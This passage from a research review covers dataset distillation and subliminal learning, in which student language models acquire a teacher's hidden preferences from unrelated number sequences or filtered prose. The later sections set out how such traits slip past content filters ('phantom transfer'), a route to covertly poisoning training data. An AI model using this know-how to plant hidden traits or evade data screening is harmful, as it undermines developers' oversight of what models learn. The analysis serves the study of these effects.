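Leaving out the pyramid filled the images with fine patterns that Cazenavette and colleagues compare to adversarial ones. Probes trained on these images instead of the smoother ones scored only 1.5 points lower on the source model but 10.7 points lower on the other models, so the patterns seem to be largely model-specific.

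When images were distilled without flips, crops and noise, the other models did much worse with them than with random photographs, which give an average of 64.3%. The optimised images must have actively misled those models. Adding flips, crops and noise during distillation forces each pattern to work in many positions, which probably removes many of the source's quirks. The same changes undid most of Crawford and colleagues' non-transferring perturbations.

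Applying more random changes at each step helps further, as the results for CLIP's images show. Every row uses the same kind of changes, and "rounds" is the number of altered copies of the images used at each step.

| Images made or picked through CLIP | CLIP probe | MoCo-v3 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, one round | 77.3% | 41.8% |
| Gradient matching, ten rounds | 84.9% | 61.6% |
| Matching to fixed class averages, one round | 86.7% | 68.7% |
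| Matching to fixed class averages, ten rounds | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Photographs closest to the class averages | 77.1% | 74.7% |

The third and fourth rows come from Xia and colleagues, who calculate the class averages once from the full dataset instead of estimating them from a new batch at every step. This raised accuracy much more for MoCo-v3 than for CLIP, which means that much of the original failure came from the optimisation procedure rather than from a difference between the two models that couldn't be overcome. But the photographs selected using CLIP still gave MoCo-v3 the best result.

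### Transfer and the alignment of features

Cazenavette and colleagues then asked whether models that represent photographs alike also learn better from each other's distilled images. They measured alignment by how much each photograph's nearest neighbours overlap between the two models, one of the measures Klabunde and colleagues used. They measured transfer by giving each ImageNet test photograph the label of the closest distilled image in the receiving model's feature space, then normalising the accuracy.

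| Pair | Alignment | Transfer from the first to the second | Transfer from the second to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and MoCo-v3 | 0.18 | 46.6 | 57.2 |
| CLIP and DINO-v2 | 0.21 | 69.5 | 77.2 |
| CLIP and EVA-02 | 0.26 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 | 0.30 | 70.2 | 76.8 |
| DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 | 0.31 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| DINO-v2 and EVA-02 | 0.39 | 95.5 | 86.1 |

They report a strong correlation but give no coefficient. These figures give a correlation of 0.83 across the 12 directions. Averaging the two directions for each pair gives 0.86 across six pairs, just above the 0.81 needed for significance at the 5% level. Removing the CLIP and MoCo-v3 pair lowers the correlation to 0.77, below the 0.88 needed with five pairs. The pairs also share models, so they are not independent. The relationship is plausible but rests on very little data.

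Alignment between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer is better in one direction than the other. It also gives the wrong order in some cases. CLIP is more closely aligned with EVA-02 than with DINO-v2, but it learns better from DINO-v2's images. DINO-v2 is the best outside source for each of the other models, and its probe is also the most accurate when trained on all the photographs. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that a better model produces more general images.

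The formula from Xia and colleagues suggests why alignment should matter. A distilled image gives the probe the direction of a class in the source model's features. That direction remains correct in the receiving model if the two models arrange photographs similarly and the image looks natural enough for both to treat it alike. Alignment is measured on ordinary photographs, so it can't ensure that the models treat images full of fine patterns alike. The correlation may therefore depend on the pyramid and the random changes, but Cazenavette and colleagues do not report it without them.

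Distilled images sometimes show how models differ. In the Spawrious dataset, each of four dog breeds has its own background in the training photographs, and the test photographs swap the backgrounds. A DINO-v2 probe trained on all the photographs scored 78.1%, while a MoCo-v3 probe scored 35.8%. The images distilled through DINO-v2 show recognisable dogs, but those distilled through MoCo-v3 show little except the backgrounds. Both the dogs and the backgrounds predict the training labels, so transfer can fail even though neither model relies on a quirk, as with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

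### Distilled data as a summary of a task's few dimensions

In *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026), Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi give a theoretical explanation of how a very small set of images can hold so much information. They study networks with one hidden layer on tasks where each input has d random values, but the correct answer depends on only r combinations of them, where r is much smaller than d. A network therefore needs to learn only those r combinations.

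They distil the training in two stages. The first synthetic set replaces the photographs' role in training the hidden layer, and the second does the same for the output layer. They prove that one step of gradient matching turns a random starting point x into approximately

H x

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the function that the network has to learn. This matrix removes every direction that doesn't affect the answer. For example, suppose the answer is the square of the first input value minus 1. Then H has a single non-zero entry, 2, and a starting point whose first value is 0.3 becomes a point with a first value of 0.6 and almost nothing elsewhere. The distilled point contains no example of the task in the ordinary sense, but it tells a network where to look.

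About r² such points are enough to train the hidden layer, and one can be enough when r is 1. Storing both synthetic sets takes roughly r²d + L numbers, where L is the number of hidden units, compared with roughly dL for the network. With 1,000 input values (d), 3 relevant directions (r) and 10,000 hidden units, that is about 19,000 numbers instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

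The first set should transfer between architectures more easily than the second. It describes the task, so any network that needs the same directions could use it. Kinoshita and colleagues describe the second set as specific to the architecture, because it encodes the final weights of one particular output layer. The CIFAR-10 results loosely fit this prediction. Trajectory matching copies a ConvNet's weights more closely than gradient matching does, and most of what it added over gradient matching was useful only to ConvNets.

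Averaging over random initializations separates the directions that come from the task from those particular to one network. The proof requires the number of initializations times the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as d⁴, so distillation takes a lot of compute. The proof by Kumano and colleagues for wide networks relied on similar averaging, but over the random units within a single network.

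The main theorem doesn't prove transfer to new starting weights, because it assumes that the final network starts from a fixed set of weights chosen before distillation. In an experiment with ten input values, however, Kinoshita and colleagues distilled one point from a task, used it to prepare networks with new random weights, and then trained the output layers on a different task that depended on the same direction. The networks learned the new task from relatively few examples. They all had one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a point would help a different architecture.

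The theory also doesn't establish whether the portable directions are brittle. Its inputs vary equally in every direction, so no direction is easy to reverse just because the data vary little along it.

### Whether distilled images contain brittle features

Networks trained on distilled images are easily fooled by adversarial examples. Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, trained ConvNets on several CIFAR-10 sets and attacked them with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. With ten trajectory-matched images per class, accuracy was 54.0% on ordinary photographs and 3.7% under attack. With 50 per class, it was 62.7% and 2.0%.

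This doesn't prove that the distilled images contain non-robust features. Networks trained on ordinary photographs are brittle too, and Nakkiran's black-and-white images produced a brittle network even though they contained no brittle pattern. A network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs would be a useful control.

Lai and colleagues also made a more robust set by matching the weights of an adversarially trained network, after smoothing how those weights changed during training. Ordinary training on this set, with one image per class, gave the following accuracy on unperturbed photographs.

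| Distilled set | ConvNet | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trajectory matching | 38.6% | 25.4% | 28.2% | 17.2% |
| Matched to an adversarially trained network | 36.0% | 29.0% | 30.7% | 19.3% |

The robust set was slightly worse for the architecture that produced it and slightly better for VGG11 and ResNet-18. The difference for AlexNet was smaller than the variation between runs. Springer and colleagues similarly found that adversarial perturbations became more general when the source had a little adversarial training. If standard distilled images contain brittle patterns that suit only the source, a more robust source should remove some of them. But smoothing the path may also have made the images work better on other architectures, and Lai and colleagues don't report how each change affected those architectures.

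They also ran distilled images through an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and plotted its internal features in two dimensions. The network clearly separated three classes of standard distilled images but mixed up the classes of robust ones. The standard images must therefore contain patterns that ordinary networks use, though the plot can't show how many of those patterns a small perturbation would reverse.

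None of these studies directly measures non-robust features in distilled images, though existing methods would allow it. Researchers could train a network on distilled images, then test it on the robust-only and non-robust-only versions of photographs from earlier experiments. This would show which kind of feature the network had learned, and a network trained on an equal number of photographs would provide the baseline. Repeating the test with several receiving architectures would show whether the non-robust part of the signal is also the part that fails to transfer.

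## Traits passed on through unrelated teacher output

Dataset distillation adjusts every pixel of a synthetic image to control what a model learns from it. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from unrelated output that nobody adjusted to teach that trait. The student usually starts from the teacher's weights, whereas the students in the mislabelled-image experiments started from scratch.

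### Number sequences and noise images

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the number experiment of Cloud and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The researchers gave the teacher its love of cats through a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. After training the student, they asked it for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 20 times each, and counted the answers that contained "cat".

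The effect can be very large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same model in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt, answered "cat" 2.9% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues also devised a much smaller version of the experiment with handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs, but its extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher. It trains on images of random noise, without any digit images or labels, to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.

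*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports results for this version across 100 random seeds. On average, the students classified 55.28% of real test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

Wallace's students also learned to recognize digits without training on images of them, but they trained on the source's digit labels. Those labels mean the same thing in every network, unlike the three extra outputs.

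### Why a shared start points the student towards the task

Li, Ying and colleagues explain the digit version through the layers that all the outputs share, called the backbone. If g(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes for an image x, the digit outputs z and the extra outputs h are

z(x) = W_z g(x) and h(x) = W_h g(x)

Training on h can therefore affect z only by changing the backbone. The simplest case has one training step for each model. The teacher trains on a digit image x_o, and the student then trains on a noise image x_u to match the teacher's h. The student's digit outputs for x_o change by approximately

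Δz ≈ η η_T · M Mᵀ · (−∇ℓ), where M = W_z K(x_o, x_u) W_hᵀ

Here η and η_T are the two step sizes, and −∇ℓ is the change in the digit outputs that would lower the teacher's loss fastest. The entries of the kernel K are large when weight changes that alter the features of one of the two images also alter those of the other.

The formula contains M twice because there are two training steps. Training the teacher on digits changes its extra outputs through Mᵀ, and training the student on the teacher's extra outputs changes the student's digit outputs through M. Multiplying by Mᵀ and then by M can turn a direction by at most a right angle, so the student's digit outputs can't move against the teacher's correction and usually move partly along it.

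An invented network with two weights, a and b, shows why the models need the same initial weights. Both weights begin at 1, and training should raise the digit output, a − b. One step takes the teacher to a = 1.3 and b = 0.7. The student then takes one step, of size 0.1, towards the teacher's new extra output. The table gives three cases, all with an extra output that starts at 3.

| Teacher's extra output | Student's extra output | Value the student aims for | Student's new a and b | Student's digit output |
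|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 2a + b | 3.3 | 1.06 and 1.03 | +0.03 |
| a + 2b | a + 2b | 2.7 | 0.97 and 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 2a + b | a + 2b | 3.3 | 1.03 and 1.06 | −0.03 |

In the first two rows, the student's digit output rises whether the teacher's extra output went up or down, because the teacher and student have the same wiring. In the last row, the student matches the extra output through different wiring, and its digit output falls. Networks with unrelated starting weights have unrelated wiring, so matching the extra output is as likely to lower the student's digit output as to raise it.

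In Li, Ying and colleagues' experiments on a network with one hidden layer, the student reached 75.16% accuracy when it started from the same weights as its teacher and 9.52% when it started from different ones. A student that trained only its backbone reached 73.11%, while one with a frozen backbone stayed at 8.37%, the same as with no training.

Real training takes many steps on many images, which breaks the exact symmetry of the formula. Li, Ying and colleagues argue that the resulting interference averages out while the helpful part accumulates, but they assume this averaging without proving it. Kitkana and Arora provide direct evidence for it. At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed this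 small helpful component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

The student therefore learns from a faint but consistent bias, as in the case of the mislabelled photographs. But the two cases differ in which inputs work. Kumano and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students learned nothing about photographs from perturbed noise. In the digit version of subliminal learning, Li, Ying and colleagues found that noise worked better than real digits. They suggest that noise engages more of the backbone, so its kernel overlaps more with that of any given digit. The noise only has to engage weights that also matter for digits, so the student doesn't need to find a digit-like pattern in it.

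Networks learned from adversarial perturbations made with a different architecture, so they must have copied features rather than weights. The kernel argument doesn't guarantee transfer between architectures, because their weights don't correspond and the two halves of the formula no longer match. It shows that, under its assumptions, starting from the same weights is enough to align the models, but it doesn't rule out transfer between models that start differently.

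### A prompt that acts like a steering vector

The kernel analysis starts from a change in the teacher's weights, but a system prompt doesn't change them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to extend the analysis to prompted teachers. A language model passes lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A steering vector is a fixed list added to these activations to change the model's behaviour. Adding the same vector at a layer every time is equivalent to changing a constant in that layer, so a prompt that acts like a steering vector also acts like a small change in weights.

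Blank and colleagues estimate the teacher's vector as

v_teacher = average of [ activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt ]

over many number requests. The student's vector, v_student, is the average change in its activations caused by fine-tuning. The two became closely aligned during training, while a control student's vector had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the teacher's.

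The researchers also tested whether the vectors matter by changing them. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they steered an unprompted teacher with v_teacher, its numbers passed on the trait. In a trained student, resetting the component along v_student to its original value removed more than half of the trait, so this direction accounts for most of the trait, though perhaps not all of it.

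On one account, using a vector to steer a model towards cats has two kinds of effect. Some effects, such as naming cats as a favourite animal, follow from what cats are and would also appear in other models. Others, such as a slight preference for certain numbers, depend on accidental connections within the model. A student built on the same model can predict the steered teacher's numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer cats. In a different model, the direction for cats would affect numbers differently, so training on the same numbers would not push the student towards it.

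Blank and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which belong to different model families. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait, then measured whether this helped it predict text written under that trait's influence. Steering helped most reliably with a model's own text. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting numbers generated by Qwen. Of the work on subliminal learning, this experiment comes closest to testing prediction transfer, because the receiving model is not trained on the signal.

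A vector doesn't need a meaning to pass from teacher to student. Students also learned to imitate teachers steered with random vectors, although this gave them no recognisable trait. These students resemble the one in the linear example that copied a sampling error.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports evidence against the steering account. Students of steered teachers imitate the teacher's vector, but students of prompted teachers do not, even though they acquire the preference just as well. However, Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift that the system prompt itself produced, while the other experiment, on Gemma and Llama models, used a vector for the animal, calculated from requests such as "Tell me about" followed by its name. A student could copy the effect of a prompt without moving along the animal vector. That may explain why the students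 of prompted teachers did not imitate the vector, but not why an attempt to train a steering vector on those teachers' numbers also failed.

More complex traits don't fit one vector so well. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed anything related to counting or spelling and trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining 11,000 answers. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a control trained on the original model's answers. When they fine-tuned only the attention weights of both teacher and student, which control how the model combines information from different words, the student reached 59.8%. The best steering vector they could find reached 48.8% and failed completely on counts outside the training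 range, where the attention-only student still got 11.1% right.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these language-model experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but at rank 8, B and A together have only 64,000.

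Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. In their experiments, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. At rank 32, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt.

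Feng and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned one in 3%. With 500,000 sequences, the students at every rank they tested and the fully fine-tuned student all acquired the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M.

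The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to produce with little data. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which a developer trying to avoid hidden traits would not do. When they instead chose the rate at which the student model best predicted new number sequences, the preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

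One possible explanation is that a favourite animal corresponds to a simple change in the model, and that limits on fine-tuning favour such changes over memorising individual sequences. Penalising large weight changes had the same effect as using a low rank, which supports this explanation. At low and intermediate ranks, one or two directions in each weight matrix carried nearly all the preference. A harder task may need more directions. In the digit version, accuracy rose until about rank 16 with enough noise images, whereas animal preferences transferred best at rank 1.

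### Students built on other models

The numbers contain no readable reference to an animal, so training a student from another model family tests how much of the signal transfers between families. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, all generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the LoRA setting. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

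The Llama model might learn poorly from any teacher's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests otherwise, because Llama students in that experiment named the target animal almost every time after training on numbers from a prompted Llama teacher. But Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. The right control would be to train a Llama student on Llama's numbers with Feng and colleagues' settings.

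Tang and colleagues separated some of the differences between models by using model families in which they could compare random starting weights and training data. For the Pythia models, they varied the starting weights and the order of the training text. The released models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights turned out not to, so they trained new ones. For the OLMo models, they varied the starting weights and the collection of training text (the corpus).

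The researchers trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than every matching control student did. The last column shows the median gain over the matched control, in percentage points, for those students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
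| Pythia, same start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

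Every row shows more successes than chance would produce. For Pythia models that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat all their controls, while chance would produce more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not require a shared random start. But the gains are small, and the typical gain is smaller than the medians suggest because they leave out the students that did not succeed. The strongest Pythia results across models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

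Swapping the teacher and student could also greatly change how much transferred, even when the two models had the same size and architecture. Within Pythia, each training stage had one score for how well it transmits a preference and another for how well it acquires one. The product of the teacher's transmission score and the student's acquisition score accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation between stages, after a correction for how close the stages were. No single measure of similarity can capture this asymmetry or explain why CLIP and MoCo-v3 learned unequally from each other's distilled images.

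### What shared features predict for the numbers

According to the shared-feature explanation, a signal carries to another model when both models have learned the same association from similar data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives the example of a cat-loving teacher that might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If associations like this carried most of the preference, Qwen's numbers should have passed it to Llama nearly as well as to Qwen. The large gap between the two suggests that most of the signal is model-specific.

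An experiment with noisy weights supports this conclusion. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should blur associations learned from data but also create new accidental connections shared by teacher and student. With the noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Giving the teacher and student different noise would test more directly whether they need to share these accidental connections.

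The shared-feature explanation correctly predicts that a signal made of accidental connections will transfer poorly between models. It doesn't predict the strong transfer within one model, because those connections aren't useful in real data. Explaining that result also requires shared weights.

This is partly because of how researchers test the student. A student trained on mislabelled photographs learns to respond to patterns that also appear in real test photographs. In the number experiment, the training data contain only numbers, but the test questions are about animals. The student's answer changes as a side effect of fitting the numbers, in a way that depends on how its weights connect numbers and animals. The student in the linear example could copy a quirk without sharing the source's starting weights because the test used the quirk itself.

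The small remaining transfer between models might come from shared features. The OLMo results offer some support for this. Among models with different starting weights, sharing a corpus raised the share of successful students from 37% to 48% and the median gain from 2.5 to 3.4 points. Sharing starting weights produced no similar improvement among models with different corpora. The Pythia results suggest otherwise, because sharing starting weights helped much more than sharing text order. But all the Pythia models trained on the same corpus, so their results can't show how much the content of the text matters.

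Tang and colleagues also tested how much information the numbers need to contain. They kept only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a reply, then drew every number in the student's data independently from those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Whether a portable signal lies in simple frequencies or in longer patterns seems to depend on the model family.

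In another of their experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word or word fragment, instead of training on sampled numbers. The preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which at first looks like much stronger evidence of portability. But in a test with smaller models of the same design, students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage.

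The probabilities can include the word "bear" even when the text never does, so the student may receive the preference directly. In one version, the researchers trained the student on only the teacher's most likely options, with animal names removed. Almost nothing then passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. This kind of transfer is therefore weak evidence that different models share hidden associations between unrelated things.

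### Meaning left behind in ordinary text

Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher to favour an entity such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, then had it answer everyday instructions. They removed every answer that mentioned the entity and used another language model to look for subtler signs of the preference. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. Feng and colleagues describe and repeat this experiment, which is called phantom transfer.

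Some of the meaning seems to have survived the filters. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", and found one in about 1 in 200 answers. A newer model, given the same filtering instructions, rejected about half of the sampled answers containing a listed word, but only 2% of the others. When the researchers generated a new set of answers and filtered it with this model, students at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. That comparison used one seed. The preference didn't disappear, so the remaining signal could be fainter meaning or something specific to the model.

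The shared-feature explanation fits this case well. Models trained on human writing learn to associate reverence with religion, whatever their starting weights, so a slight excess of reverent words can move any of them in the same direction. The signal also resembles the faint robust features that Goh found in the random CIFAR-10 dataset. A person who knew what to look for might recognise it, though not from any single answer.

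### Superposition as a possible common cause

*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, a post marked as work in progress, proposes that the accidental connections come from superposition, the overlap between the directions that represent features in a layer. A layer with five units can represent only five features if their directions are all at right angles. It can represent more if the directions overlap, but activating one feature then slightly activates others. If the features for certain numbers happen to overlap with those for liking an animal, training on the numbers could strengthen that preference.

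The post tests the idea in small networks that compress 20 input features into five hidden units and reconstruct them. A network learns only five features when many are active at once, but if each is rarely active, it represents more than five by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. In one test, a student copied the teacher's outputs for every feature except one. It didn't learn the missing feature without superposition, but when each feature was inactive 99% of the time, it learned the missing one as strongly as the teacher had. In a harder test, the student trained only on extra teacher outputs that had never been trained. With enough superposition, it recovered the teacher's features at 30% to 50% of their original strength.

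The evidence from language models is weaker. Numbers from animal-loving Gemma 2 9B teachers activated slightly more features than ordinary numbers, but the additional features were no more likely to concern animals. The post also reports subliminal learning in Gemma 2 9B but not in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which it takes as an early sign that the effect grows with model size, as superposition may also do. However, Tang and colleagues found strong transfer between identical copies of Pythia-160M, which is far smaller than either Gemma model.

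The post notes a similarity to adversarial examples, which other researchers have also linked to superposition. Overlap between features could let an attacker activate the feature for "plane" through many small changes to pixels that have nothing to do with planes. But if the overlaps depend on a model's random initialization, other models should respond differently to those changes. Superposition would then explain perturbations like Nakkiran's, which affect only the model they were made for, better than it explains ordinary ones, which transfer. Superposition could explain both only if the training data made separately trained models overlap some of the same features. The post's experiments don't test this.
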